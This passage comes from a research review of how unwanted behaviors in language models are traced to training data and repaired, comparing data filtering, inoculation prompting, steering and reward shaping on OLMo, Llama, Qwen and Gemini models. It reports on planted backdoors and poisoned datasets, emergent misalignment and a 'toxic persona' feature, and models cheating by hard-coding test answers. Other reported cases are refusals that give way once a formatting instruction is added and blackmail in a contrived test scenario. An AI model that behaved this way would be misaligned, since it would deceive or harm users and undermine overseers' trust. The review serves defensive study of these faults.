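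Rewriting also requires the developer to know what a good answer looks like. This is easy for abstention and refusal, where a few standard replies are enough, but harder for faults such as subtly bad reasoning.

### The weaknesses of planted behaviors

Most of these tests use planted faults. Goodfire's *Probe Based Data Attribution* points out that existing benchmarks for data attribution generally rely on deliberately poisoned datasets. Researchers then know which examples are bad, but the problem may also be too easy. In a dataset where half the examples are bad, the bad ones are similar to each other and often obvious to a reader. A real dataset may contain many mildly bad examples, or cause a fault through examples that look good.

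Planted behaviors can also be fragile. Fine-tuning a model to talk like a pirate can remove a backdoor, even though the new training data never include the trigger. Backdoors that exist only because of a fixed system prompt are especially easy to remove, and those planted with LoRA tend to be weaker than those planted by training all the weights. If a sophisticated repair removes such a behavior, almost any other training might have removed it too.

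This is a bigger problem for repairs to a finished model, such as unlearning, than for retraining tests. Retraining tests start again from the original model and can use the removal of random examples as a control. A test of further training needs a similar control, such as fine-tuning on unrelated data while checking that the model keeps its other abilities.

The way researchers plant a behavior also affects how easily they can read it from the model's activations. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used several training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then tried to identify the quirks with four interpretability methods, including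 activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

Success at finding the quirks depended strongly on the training method, the quirk, the base model and the source of the training data. Quirks were often harder to find when Szablewski and colleagues built them into the normal DPO stage than when they added them afterward. They were generally hardest to find in the 96 "students", which learned a quirk by imitating another model's answers. Activation oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in students, compared with 41.1% in the models trained directly. This may be because the students learned from answers in an ordinary style, while the original training data had an unnatural style that left traces in the activations.

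Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data, as in the half-bad datasets, didn't reliably make the quirks harder to find. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it made them harder to find in two, easier in two, and little different in the other four. Adding harmless data is therefore not enough to make a planted fault realistic.

Szablewski and colleagues did not test data attribution, and their models had only about 1 billion parameters. But Concept Influence, projection difference and probes all depend on a usable direction for the trait, and a planted trait may have an unusually clear one. Rosser and Lee's results are a more direct reason for caution, because the probe and the LLM judge that nearly eliminated their planted fault mostly did no better than random removal on behaviors that OLMo 3 had learned from ordinary training data.

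## The same behavior treated through the model and through the data

Most experiments test only one kind of repair, and their results are hard to compare because the models and faults differ. A few studies have treated the same behavior through both the model and the data. The broadest, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), uses features inside a model to predict what it will learn from a preference dataset, then tests four ways to stop it from learning an unwanted trait. Most of the researchers work at Goodfire, which is building these techniques into a product called Silico, according to its *Predictive Data Debugging*. Goodfire therefore has a commercial interest in the results, although the paper reports several failures.

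### Predicting what preference data will teach

Bhalla and colleagues studied Dolci, an open dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs for DPO. If a concept appears more often in the accepted answers than in the rejected ones, DPO will probably teach it, whether or not anyone intended that. An SAE provides a list of concepts to check:

1. Run the SAE on both answers in every pair, and group features that tend to be active together. This gave 814 feature clusters, each standing for something like religious discussion or refusal.
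2. Sort the pairs into 512 groups by the concepts that appear in either answer, ignoring which answer was accepted.
3. In each group, check whether a feature cluster appears more in the accepted answers or in the rejected ones.

For pair $i$ and feature cluster $R$, the score is

$$u_i = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{g \in R} \left( \mathbf{1}\{c_{i,g} > 0.01\} - \mathbf{1}\{r_{i,g} > 0.01\} \right)$$

where $c_{i,g}$ is the share of tokens in the accepted answer on which feature $g$ is active, and $r_{i,g}$ is the same for the rejected answer. A feature counts as +1 if it appears only in the accepted answer, −1 if it appears only in the rejected one, and 0 otherwise. The prediction for a group is its average score minus the average over all the other pairs. Suppose the refusal cluster averages −0.3 in pairs about illegal drugs and +0.1 elsewhere. The difference is −0.4, so DPO should make the model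 refuse less often when users ask about drugs. The subtraction removes differences that run through the whole dataset, such as accepted answers being longer.

Bhalla and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, and the predictions closely matched the changes in the model's answers ($R^2 = 0.9$). A second version of the method starts from the subject of the prompt and identifies which concepts the accepted answers favor for that subject. Its predictions were less accurate ($R^2 = 0.58$), perhaps because many of these subjects make up only about 0.1% of the data.

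The 0.9 comes from a fairly easy test, since the prompts came from Dolci itself and the same kind of SAE features measured the outcome. But the method also found problems that users would notice. It predicted that DPO would weaken the model's refusals of harmful requests, and standard safety tests confirmed this. It also found that Dolci teaches the model to flatter people who ask nonsensical physics questions, and to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and the smell kills the fish, which few developers would have tested for.

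Goodfire argues that this works better than having an LLM read the dataset, because the LLM's reading is only a guess at what training will teach. The claim is plausible for rare subjects, but a fair test would give an LLM judge the same pairs and compare its predictions with this method's.

### Four ways to stop a model from learning a trait

Bhalla and colleagues derive their repairs from a standard result about training with rewards. If training maximizes a reward $r$ but penalizes the model for moving too far from its original behavior, the best possible outcome is

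$$\pi_*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ gives the original probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. DPO aims at the same outcome without computing a separate reward. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and flattery adds 2 points to an answer's reward. Training then makes that answer $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely, relative to an equally good answer without flattery. To prevent this, a developer has to cancel the 2 points or account for them in some other way. The four repairs do this at different places:

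- Data filtering deletes the training examples, or the individual tokens, that a classifier associates with the trait.
- Inoculation prompting adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the trait. The developer leaves the instruction out when the model is in use.
- Steering during training adds the trait's direction to the activations, so the weights don't have to change to produce the trait. The developer stops adding it after training.
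- Reward shaping subtracts a score for the trait from the reward, giving $r' = r - \lambda s$. The score $s$ can come from a probe, a direction or an SAE feature, and $\lambda$ sets the strength.

These repairs don't divide neatly into mechanistic and data-based ones. Filtering changes the data, but the classifiers in this study mostly use the model's activations. Inoculation prompting also changes the data and requires no access to the model's internals.

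Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, is closely related to steering. It removes a concept's direction from the activations during fine-tuning, so the model has to learn the task without it. Bhalla and colleagues instead adjust how much the concept contributes to the reward.

Inoculation prompting is the least intuitive of the four. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on programming solutions that cheated by hard-coding the answer to a visible test. They added instructions such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case" to the training prompts. With two of their four instructions, the model later wrote more correct programs than it had before fine-tuning, even though every solution in its training data cheated. Unrelated instructions worked much worse, so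 changing the prompt doesn't alone explain the benefit.

The wording of the instruction can matter a great deal. In an experiment on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing the instruction that most strongly brings out the trait before training. This rule predicted success fairly well in four of five cases, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. It failed in the programming experiment, where the model had not been trained to follow instructions and ignored all of them beforehand. Applying the rule requires a few measurements of the model's behavior, but no mechanistic explanation or training-data attribution.

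### Five planted traits

To check that the repairs work, Bhalla and colleagues planted five traits in Llama-3.1-8B, one at a time: cheerfulness, formality, overconfidence, avoiding conflict, and mentioning goblins. For each one, they rewrote about 5% of the SFT answers to show it and replaced about 5% of the DPO pairs with new ones in which only the accepted answer showed the trait.

The goblin model mentioned goblins in about 50% of its answers to a set of ability tests. When a user asked it to explain the disease sarcoidosis to a five-year-old, it described "a little goblin party in your lungs". After reward shaping, the model described clumps of cells instead.

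Inoculation prompting, steering and reward shaping substantially reduced the planted traits, though the amount varied by trait. Token filtering was less reliable for broader traits. This makes sense because a filter can delete the word "goblin", but overconfidence may come from the tone of a whole answer rather than from any one word.

The experiment shows that these repairs can work when the developer already knows the trait. Bhalla and colleagues computed each direction from new pairs of answers, one written to show the trait and one written to lack it. They also didn't test deleting the altered examples, the most obvious data repair, because that would amount to ordinary training on clean data. The experiment with planted traits therefore can't show whether a mechanistic repair is better than finding and removing the responsible examples.

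### Repairing what Dolci teaches

The tests on Dolci's own faults are more informative. One fault is excessive formatting, which a simple text search can measure. Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce bold text, emojis, tables, horizontal rules and dashes, one at a time. Token filtering and reward shaping worked best, generally returning formatting to its level before DPO with little loss on OLMES, a set of general ability tests.

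But the repairs were much less precise than intended. Reducing one kind of formatting usually reduced the others too, apparently because a probe for bold text also responded to heavy formatting in general. SAE features had fewer side effects but removed less of the formatting. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the SAE had split each kind of formatting into several narrow features, such as bold text in different markup languages, and that the repair covered only some of them. A developer who wants fewer emojis but the same number of tables would have to accept a smaller reduction in emojis.

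For the weakened refusals, they tested four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, training the largest on a similar preference dataset called Tulu 3. Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently made models refuse more harmful requests without also refusing more harmless ones. It also kept much of DPO's improvement in general ability. Filtering can at best remove the data's effect, while reward shaping with a large enough $\lambda$ can push the model in the opposite direction. Similarly, Luo and colleagues found that rewriting examples changed refusals much more than deleting them did.

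Inoculation prompting did not consistently improve refusals, so Bhalla and colleagues left it out of the refusal results. Steering also did poorly at first, when they added the refusal direction while the model processed the accepted answers. Some of those answers complied with harmful requests, and training weakened the direction's effect on the model. Adding the direction on the rejected answers worked better, because many of those were refusals and the steering reduced the pressure to unlearn them.

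The four narrowest faults were the hardest to fix. Two were the fan fiction and the flattery about physics. DPO also made the model better at recognizing which benchmark a question came from and more likely to invent web links on sensitive subjects. The best repair for each fault reduced it on average, but the reduction was statistically reliable only for the links, and Goodfire acknowledges that the model still invented more of them than it had before DPO. Bhalla and colleagues reported only the best of several repairs for each fault, which makes the method look somewhat better than it would otherwise.

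These failures occur partly because a narrow fault, such as flattery about physics, combines several concepts. Penalizing either flattery or physics everywhere would affect many good answers. Dolci also contains few examples of flattery outside physics. The model already scored high on general tests of flattery before DPO, and DPO hardly changed the score. Increasing $\lambda$ brought flattery back to about its earlier level, and increasing it further damaged general ability without reducing flattery.

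For the fan fiction, Bhalla and colleagues deleted the matching examples from the DPO data, but DPO still made the behavior more common. They then found a much larger set of similar examples in the SFT data. Their explanation is that the model had already learned to write such stories, and other fan fiction in the DPO data strengthened that tendency. A developer who attributes a fault only to the last stage of training may therefore delete examples from that stage and leave similar ones in the earlier data.

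### Persona features

Emergent misalignment allows another comparison, because researchers have repaired it both by steering and by further training. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used an SAE with 2.1 million features to compare OpenAI's GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, steered the original model with each, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

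The strongest feature, "toxic persona", is most active on speech by morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) put the fix rate from this kind of steering at about 85%. Wang and colleagues limited the steering strength so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent.

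Further fine-tuning was a much simpler repair and removed more of the misalignment. Wang and colleagues used about 120 examples of secure code to fine-tune a model that had become misaligned through training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Afterward, only 0.1% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. When they instead used correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, 0.5% were misaligned. Neither repair used the SAE or traced the fault to particular examples, though the developer did have to know that the model was misaligned.

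The persona feature was more useful for noticing the problem. When only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, the model gave no misaligned answers in the standard test, but the feature was already more active. Misaligned answers appeared only when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. A developer could therefore use the feature as a warning to check the data, but would have to fine-tune a model first and wouldn't learn which examples were bad.

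In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the steering experiment on four open models. The table shows their most successful examples on models fine-tuned on bad medical advice. In each example, the repair strengthens a feature that the fine-tuning had suppressed.

| Model | Feature strengthened | Misaligned before | Misaligned after | Fix rate |
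|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Claims about the assistant's role | 22.9% | 1.7% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Warnings about safety and consent | 20.7% | 2.5% | 88% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Polite expressions of uncertainty | 27.5% | 1.3% | 95% |

Steering worked less well on models trained on bad security advice, and it didn't make the answers more coherent. The figures may also overstate how well steering works, because Vetter and colleagues measured them on the same eight questions they used to compare features and steering strengths. The features that caused the most misalignment in a healthy model were often poor targets for repair. In Qwen and Gemma 2, suppressing the strongest of them did not consistently fix the misaligned models.

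Vetter and colleagues then used the features to search pretraining data for a source. They ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated a feature, and found many about villains, domination and manipulation. But fine-tuning on text from these documents did not reliably produce misalignment. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time.

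When another model turned the same documents into artificial conversations, the rate reached 10.4%, with much less incoherence. Conversations based on random documents produced a rate of 4.0% in the same model. The rate therefore depended on both the subject of the documents and their format. Vetter and colleagues didn't pretrain a model without the villain stories, so we don't know whether removing them would prevent the persona from forming.

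### Persona vectors and simpler defenses

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, are directions in a model's activations that represent traits. Finding them doesn't require an SAE. To get the vector for "evil", researchers take the model's average activations under a system prompt that tells it to be evil and subtract its average activations under one that tells it to be helpful. The same vector can flag training data, for instance through the projection difference that Kowal and colleagues tested.

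Developers can subtract the vector from a finished model's activations. Chen and colleagues also proposed adding it during fine-tuning, and Bhalla and colleagues later did this with their own directions.

Kaczér and colleagues compared this preventive steering with inoculation prompting and several defenses that use no explanation of the misalignment. One is a KL penalty, which discourages changes in the model's predictions. Another mixes in harmless examples equal to 5% of the fine-tuning data, chosen either at random or because deliberately misaligned models predict them much worse than a normal model does. The examples chosen the second way are meant to counteract misalignment, not to identify its cause.

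The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on insecure code and on bad legal, medical and security advice. The fix rates and incoherence figures in the table are averages over these four datasets. The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which a smaller Qwen model learned mathematics through reinforcement learning. That model's accuracy was 66% before training.

| Defense | Average fix rate | Incoherent answers | Math accuracy after training |
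|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18% | 91% |
| Persona vector | 97% | 4% | 38% |
| Inoculation prompt | 42% | 14% | 91% |
| KL penalty | 92% | 1% | 88% |
| Random harmless examples | 87% | 18% | 91% |
| Selected harmless examples | 94% | 13% | – |

The persona vector had the highest fix rate, but its lead over the selected examples and the KL penalty was small, and each misalignment score came from a single run. It also prevented the model from learning during reinforcement learning. Even at a fifth of the strength, accuracy stayed at 66%. The vector didn't cause this problem in ordinary fine-tuning on harmless tasks.

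With the KL penalty, the model could not learn a task that gave arithmetic symbols new meanings. It scored 0%, while ordinary fine-tuning reached 30%. Kaczér and colleagues therefore prefer the selected harmless examples, which had little effect on any of the harmless fine-tuning tasks.

They also consider it a drawback of the persona vector that the model learned less of the narrow bad behavior, such as giving bad legal advice, because they wanted to let a company's customers fine-tune models freely without causing broader misalignment. A developer trying to remove bad legal advice would consider the weaker learning a benefit.

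Inoculation prompting worked better in a 32-billion-parameter model than in the smaller one. The weak result in the smaller model may have come from the prompt, which told the model it was "an evil, malicious assistant". *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that such prompts often fail to bring out misalignment before training, possibly because the model refuses the role. An instruction to play a villainous adviser worked better.

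All the mechanistic repairs in these studies use directions, including those of SAE features, and none uses a full circuit. Wang and colleagues say that explaining how their features interact to produce behavior may require studying circuits. Bhalla and colleagues think more precise repairs will have to account for how concepts relate to one another, for example that bold text and tables are both kinds of formatting. A circuit might reveal such relations, but these experiments provide no evidence that knowing the circuit would improve a repair.

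### Faults that return with the right cue

Most of these fix rates come from ordinary questions, which can miss a fault that appears only in certain contexts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. They asked the same questions again, using the system prompt to instruct the model to format its answer as a Python string. A model trained on data with only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time.

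Further training on harmless data had the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 harmless conversations. The models could pass the standard test and still give misaligned answers when the prompt contained cues related to code. Wang and colleagues' repair with 120 examples may therefore have left misalignment that their test questions didn't reveal. Secure code could work better than harmless conversations because it teaches good behavior in the context where the model learned the bad behavior.

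Inoculation prompting also leaves a trait that later prompts can bring out. Daniel Tan and colleagues, whose *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) shares its main title with Wichers and colleagues' paper, trained models on insecure code with a system prompt that called the assistant malicious and evil. The models behaved well without that prompt, but the prompt "You are evil" easily brought the misalignment back, and even "You write secure code" did so to some extent. Dubiński and colleagues found that training on answers the model had written itself, or on answers that included reasoning, reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

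*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the model's activations just before it answers a prompt with its activations in the inoculated training context. The more similar the activations were, the more strongly the trait returned, and this similarity was a better predictor than similarity between the texts. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviors in Qwen2.5 models. If the result holds more widely, developers could use activations to find prompts that might bring the trait back, even after a repair that required no access to the model's internals.

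Dubiński and colleagues did not test persona vectors, SAE steering or reward shaping, so it is unclear whether those repairs leave fewer hidden faults. Their results do make incomplete filtering look riskier, because models still showed misalignment with the Python format when insecure code made up only 5% of the training data. Rosser and Lee's retrained model gave no misaligned answers even though the LLM judge had missed some bad examples, but their test questions had little to do with the financial advice in those examples. A retraining test should therefore also include prompts that resemble the bad training data.

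## Behaviors that arose in open training runs

Outside researchers can rarely find the cause of a fault that nobody planted, because most developers keep their training data private. An exception is the institute Ai2, which publishes the training data, recipes and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training) for its OLMo language models (Ai2, 2026). Anyone can therefore change one part of the training process and measure the effect.

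Two 2026 studies that used OLMo models in this way had very different results. In one, removing 8% of a preference dataset eliminated most of a harmful behavior. In the other, removing as much as 25% of an SFT dataset usually worked no better than removing random examples.

### A safety fault in OLMo 2

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, examines a fault that OLMo 2 7B acquired during DPO. Before DPO, the model refused certain harmful requests. Afterward, it still refused them on their own but often complied if the user added a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. In one example, it complied 95% of the time with the extra instruction and never without it. The fault was worse in the 32-billion-parameter version. Goodfire later found that refusals also weakened after DPO on Dolci and Tulu 3.

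To trace the fault, Xiao and Aranguri compared what had changed in the model with what each preference pair teaches. They expressed both as vectors, using activations from the model as it was before DPO. Let $h(x, y)$ be the average activation over an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. The behavior vector is the average difference between the answers given after and before DPO, on 150 prompts that bring out the fault:

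$$b = \frac{1}{150} \sum_{k=1}^{150} \left[ h(x_k, y_k^{\text{after}}) - h(x_k, y_k^{\text{before}}) \right]$$

Each preference pair has a datapoint vector, which is the difference between its accepted and rejected answers:

$$d_i = h(x_i, y_i^{\text{accepted}}) - h(x_i, y_i^{\text{rejected}})$$

The pair's score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which runs from −1 to 1:

$$s_i = \frac{b \cdot d_i}{\|b\| \, \|d_i\|}$$

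If activations consisted of only two numbers and $b = (1, 0)$, a pair with $d = (3, 4)$ would score 3/5 = 0.6. A pair with $d = (0.3, 0.4)$ would also score 0.6, because cosine similarity does not depend on the size of the difference between the answers. The method resembles projection difference, but uses the rejected answer in place of the model's own answer.

Xiao and Aranguri call the behavior vector a probe, although they don't train a classifier to get it. To check it, they steered the pre-DPO model by adding the vector to its activations. The model then complied with many more harmful requests, but only when the requests included a formatting instruction. The vector therefore influences this particular fault rather than harmful compliance in general.

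The five highest-scoring pairs all involved explicit or demeaning requests in which the accepted answer complied and the rejected one refused. Many of the top pairs also had detailed instructions about tone and format. In the lowest-scoring pairs, the accepted answer refused and the rejected one complied, so the dataset favored compliance in some pairs and refusal in others. This probably happened because Ai2's process for building the dataset did not ensure that refusals were consistently preferred. Several language models answered each prompt, GPT-4o graded the answers, and the highest-graded answer became the accepted one. The rejected answer was chosen at random from the rest.

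### Deleting pairs, swapping labels and dropping sources

The preference dataset had 378,000 pairs. Xiao and Aranguri changed it in three ways, reran DPO on each version, and tested the resulting models on 120 harmful requests that included formatting instructions. These requests came from real chatbot conversations, whereas another language model had written the 150 prompts used to build the behavior vector.

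| Change to the data | Fix rate | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 63% | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
| Swap the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% | The same, and slightly lower math scores |
| Delete every pair with an answer from any of four source models | 84% | No significant change in math scores |

Swapping probably worked better than deletion because it turns $d$ into $-d$, which reverses a pair's push instead of only removing it.

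The 84% is harder to interpret. Twenty models had written the answers in the dataset, and Xiao and Aranguri looked for the four whose accepted answers appeared most often among the 3,000 highest-scoring pairs. They used four different rankings and got four different lists. The best result came from a variant of the probe that compares each pair with all 150 prompts separately and keeps the closest match. If the twenty models had contributed equally, dropping four of them would delete about 37% of the pairs, more than four times as many as the targeted deletion. Dropping whole models is less precise, though a developer may find it easier than inspecting 30,000 pairs.

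Xiao and Aranguri also ranked the pairs with two other methods. In one, an LLM judge, GPT-5-mini, rated the toxicity of both answers in each pair, and the pair's score was the difference between the ratings. The other, a gradient-based method called LESS, ranked pairs by how closely their effect on the model's weights resembled that of 150 examples of the fault. When they removed 30,000 pairs, the probe gave the largest reduction. Both alternatives did better at the smallest removal size, so a developer who wants to delete only a few thousand pairs has no clear reason to prefer the probe.

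Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with the gradient method and $500 with the LLM judge. These figures exclude the cost of finding the 150 prompts. Xiao and Aranguri started with 8,000 harmful requests. For each request, they sampled 100 answers from each version of the model with a formatting instruction and 100 without. GPT-5-mini scored all 3.2 million answers, which would have cost about $2,100 at the LLM judge's price per answer. The probe is therefore cheap only once someone has identified the fault, though a developer who already has good examples of it could skip most of this work.

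The results are still better evidence for data repair than most experiments provide, because nobody planted the fault, the test prompts came from a separate source, and random deletion served as a baseline. The repairs also seemed to work with other kinds of formatting instruction, though that test used only ten prompts.

Xiao and Aranguri had noticed the fault while looking at real conversations. They also tried to find such faults automatically. They computed a behavior vector for each of many random prompts, compared it with random preference pairs, and grouped prompts and pairs with similar scores. One group concerned formatting and another longer greetings. Two groups contained harmful requests that the model had stopped refusing, and in one of them the matching pairs favored refusal, the opposite of what the model had learned. The method pointed to a safety problem in general terms,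 but Xiao and Aranguri don't claim it would have revealed the role of the formatting instruction.

### Seven ordinary behaviors in OLMo 3

Rosser and Lee studied SFT instead of DPO. They started from OLMo 3 7B after mid-training, a stage between pretraining and SFT that concentrates on mathematics, code, instructions and reasoning. They fine-tuned it with LoRA on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the official SFT data. The small sample made it practical to retrain the model many times.

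They picked seven behaviors that were more common after this training:

- using bold text and other structured formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning liberal on political questions
- favoring the positions of the Chinese Communist Party
- telling upset users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

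For each behavior, the researchers ranked the training examples with EK-FAC, a probe, activation changes and an LLM judge. They removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained the model, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 score its answers to 100 questions. Targeted removal clearly beat random removal only for refusal, where the probe and the LLM judge worked best.

Removing 10% of the training examples did not change how often the retrained models told users that their feelings were valid. This is especially surprising because only about 0.2% of the examples, or roughly 50, contain "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", so the 2,500 removed examples could have included all of them.

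When Rosser and Lee used the probe to remove examples that cite ethical frameworks, the behavior became rarer, but the training run had failed because the model had not learned to act as an assistant. Its scores on all the other behaviors also resembled those from before SFT. In another test, they used the LLM judge to remove increasing shares of the examples that present both sides. The behavior declined only as fast as when they removed random examples.

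Rosser and Lee's control experiment with planted financial advice shows that the probe and the LLM judge can find bad examples when those examples clearly differ from the rest. EK-FAC barely beat random removal even in this experiment, so its failure on the ordinary behaviors is not very informative.

This control is also much easier than the main experiment, because half of its examples were bad and the methods could remove as many examples as there were bad ones. The LLM judge's prompt may have made the main experiment even harder, because it told the judge to ignore each example's topic and look for indirect signs such as deference and hedging. These instructions did no harm when the bad examples were obvious, but they may have distracted the judge from examples that plainly validate someone's feelings.

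### Training on code and removing bold text

Rosser and Lee next trained the model on coding problems alone, and separately on reasoning and science problems alone. Six of the seven behaviors still appeared, although bold text and validating feelings were less common than after training on the full sample. Refusal did not increase. A developer can't expect to prevent a liberal lean by deleting political conversations if coding problems can also cause it.

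The results for refusal are consistent with particular examples teaching it. Rosser and Lee took the 25% of examples that the probe and the LLM judge had ranked highest for refusal and added them to the coding data. Refusal returned, and was more common than in the model trained without the top 10%. Removing these examples therefore weakens refusal and adding them produces it, which is stronger causal evidence than either result alone.

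They also tried editing the training examples instead of deleting them. They removed every pair of asterisks, which marks bold text in Markdown, the formatting language that chatbots use. The model used bold text in as many of its answers as before.

A commenter on the post who attempted a quick replication with Claude reported that, contrary to the post's result, removing bold text did help if it was removed from the right data and not only from the coding examples. The commenter seems to assume that the original experiment removed it only from the coding examples, but the post describes removing it from all the training data.

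The commenter also questioned how much bold text SFT had added. Rosser and Lee found bold text in 29% of answers before SFT and 96% after it, but the commenter found it in 69% before SFT when using the standard chat format. If both the 69% and the 96% are right, the training data has to account for a rise of 27 percentage points, not 67. The commenter warned that the replication might contain subtle errors and had probably used different questions. Until someone runs both versions with the same code and questions, the bold-text result is weak evidence for either side.

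### A persona already present, or a signal spread across the data?

Rosser and Lee suggest two explanations for their results. SFT may teach these behaviors through faint signals in nearly all the examples, so no small group of examples is responsible. Or the model may already have learned an assistant persona with these behaviors, and almost any SFT data might bring it out. The coding experiment fits both explanations, since coding answers could contain the faint signals or simply prompt the model to act as an assistant.

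The persona explanation predicts that the behaviors exist before SFT. This is difficult to test because the pre-SFT model's answers often drift off topic. It gave a usable answer only 14.5% of the time, compared with 49% after the small SFT run and 98% for the official SFT model. A low score for presenting both sides might therefore mean only that the answer was off topic.

To deal with this, Rosser and Lee started the model's reasoning with "Okay," which is how it usually begins when it stays on task, and separately counted only usable answers. The table combines the results with those of the other experiments.

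| Behavior | Targeted removal beats random | Appears after training on code | Present before SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides, ethical frameworks, liberal lean, favoring China | No | Yes | Mostly |
| Bold text | No | Less strongly | Partly |
| Validating feelings | No | Less strongly | Partly |
| Refusal | Yes | No | Very little |

In another test, the earlier model continued answers from the official model that had been cut off just before a behavior appeared. It usually showed the behavior, except when the behavior was validating feelings or refusing. The test is somewhat biased toward the persona explanation, because the official model wrote the start of each answer and may have led up to the behavior.

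The persona explanation accounts well for the four behaviors in the first row and for refusal, which SFT had to teach. It does not account for validating feelings, which SFT also seems to have taught, but removing the relevant examples made no difference. Perhaps the model can learn to validate feelings from any mildly sympathetic answer, in which case the signal really is spread across much of the data.

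Rosser and Lee also repeated some experiments with a version of OLMo 3 that had not gone through mid-training. This model had less of an assistant persona to bring out and needed four times as much training to act like a coherent assistant. As the persona explanation predicts, training on a narrow kind of data reproduced the behaviors less fully, and targeted removal worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings. But the models that showed less of a behavior were often worse assistants, so part of the improvement may have come from a loss of ability.

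Even if a behavior was present before SFT, training data may still have taught it. OLMo 3's mid-training data include Tulu 3, a collection that Ai2 reused in its SFT data, so the model had seen similar examples one stage earlier. Another commenter reported that a former leader of OLMo's post-training considers the boundary between mid-training and SFT increasingly blurred. Bhalla and colleagues had the same problem with fan fiction, which appeared in both the SFT and the DPO data. For the behaviors in the first row, a fair test of filtering would have to remove examples from both stages.

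The results don't extend to pretraining, which one of the researchers acknowledged after a commenter called the post's title misleading. O'Brien and colleagues kept knowledge of a biological topic out of a model, which is consistent with these results because a model can't draw on knowledge it never had.

### Replacing answers instead of deleting them

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, published in June 2026, tests several explanations in Gemini 3 Flash by changing who wrote the training answers. Two of the model's unwanted traits depended on the answers. One is date confusion, in which the model doubts that the year is 2026 when it summarizes a document from that year. The other is blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario.

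SFT was a sensible place to look for the source. In Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, Gemini models trained with only pretraining and SFT scored much like the finished models on a range of safety tests. The researchers caution that this may not hold for other companies' models or later versions of Gemini.

The pretrained Gemini 3 Flash acquired both traits when it was fine-tuned on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's SFT data with answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. It did not acquire them when it was fine-tuned on the same prompts with the dataset's own answers, which other models had written. Only the answers differed, so they must have caused the difference in behavior, and pretraining had not fixed the traits in place.

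The researchers then looked for the answers responsible. They guessed that date confusion came from the 734 prompts whose answers mention a date, and blackmail from the 540 prompts whose answers involve role-play. The results followed the same pattern for both traits:

| Answers to the selected prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Does the model have the trait? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | Yes |
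| Gemini | OLMo dataset | Yes |
| OLMo dataset | Gemini | No |
| None (prompts deleted) | Gemini | Yes, almost as much |

Replacing 5% to 7% of the answers removed each trait, while deleting the same prompts had almost no effect. After the deletion, the model has no examples of how to respond to dates, so it uses habits it picks up from Gemini's other answers. The replacement answers teach it a different way to respond. Luo and colleagues also found that rewriting examples worked better than deleting them, as did Xiao and Aranguri, though the difference they found was smaller.

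The experiment also shows a weakness of retraining tests that only delete examples. When examples are redundant, deleting some can have little effect because the others still teach the behavior, just as backup components can compensate for one that is removed. Google DeepMind compares replacing answers to activation patching, and deleting them to setting activations to zero. Rosser and Lee's results therefore show that deleting the top-ranked examples is a poor way to fix the behavior, but they don't show that those examples had no influence.

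The evidence about why traits return after deletion is mixed. When the researchers replaced answers at random, date confusion increased smoothly with the share written by Gemini. They consider this mild support for a persona that grows stronger as the model sees more consistent data, but small effects from many separate examples would produce the same curve. A third trait, distress when a user repeatedly tells the model that it is wrong, depended much more on the prompts than on who wrote the answers. This makes it unlikely that the model learns a single "Gemini" persona that includes every trait. Using Gemini's answers on just 89 prompts, less than 1% of the data, was enough to make blackmail more common.

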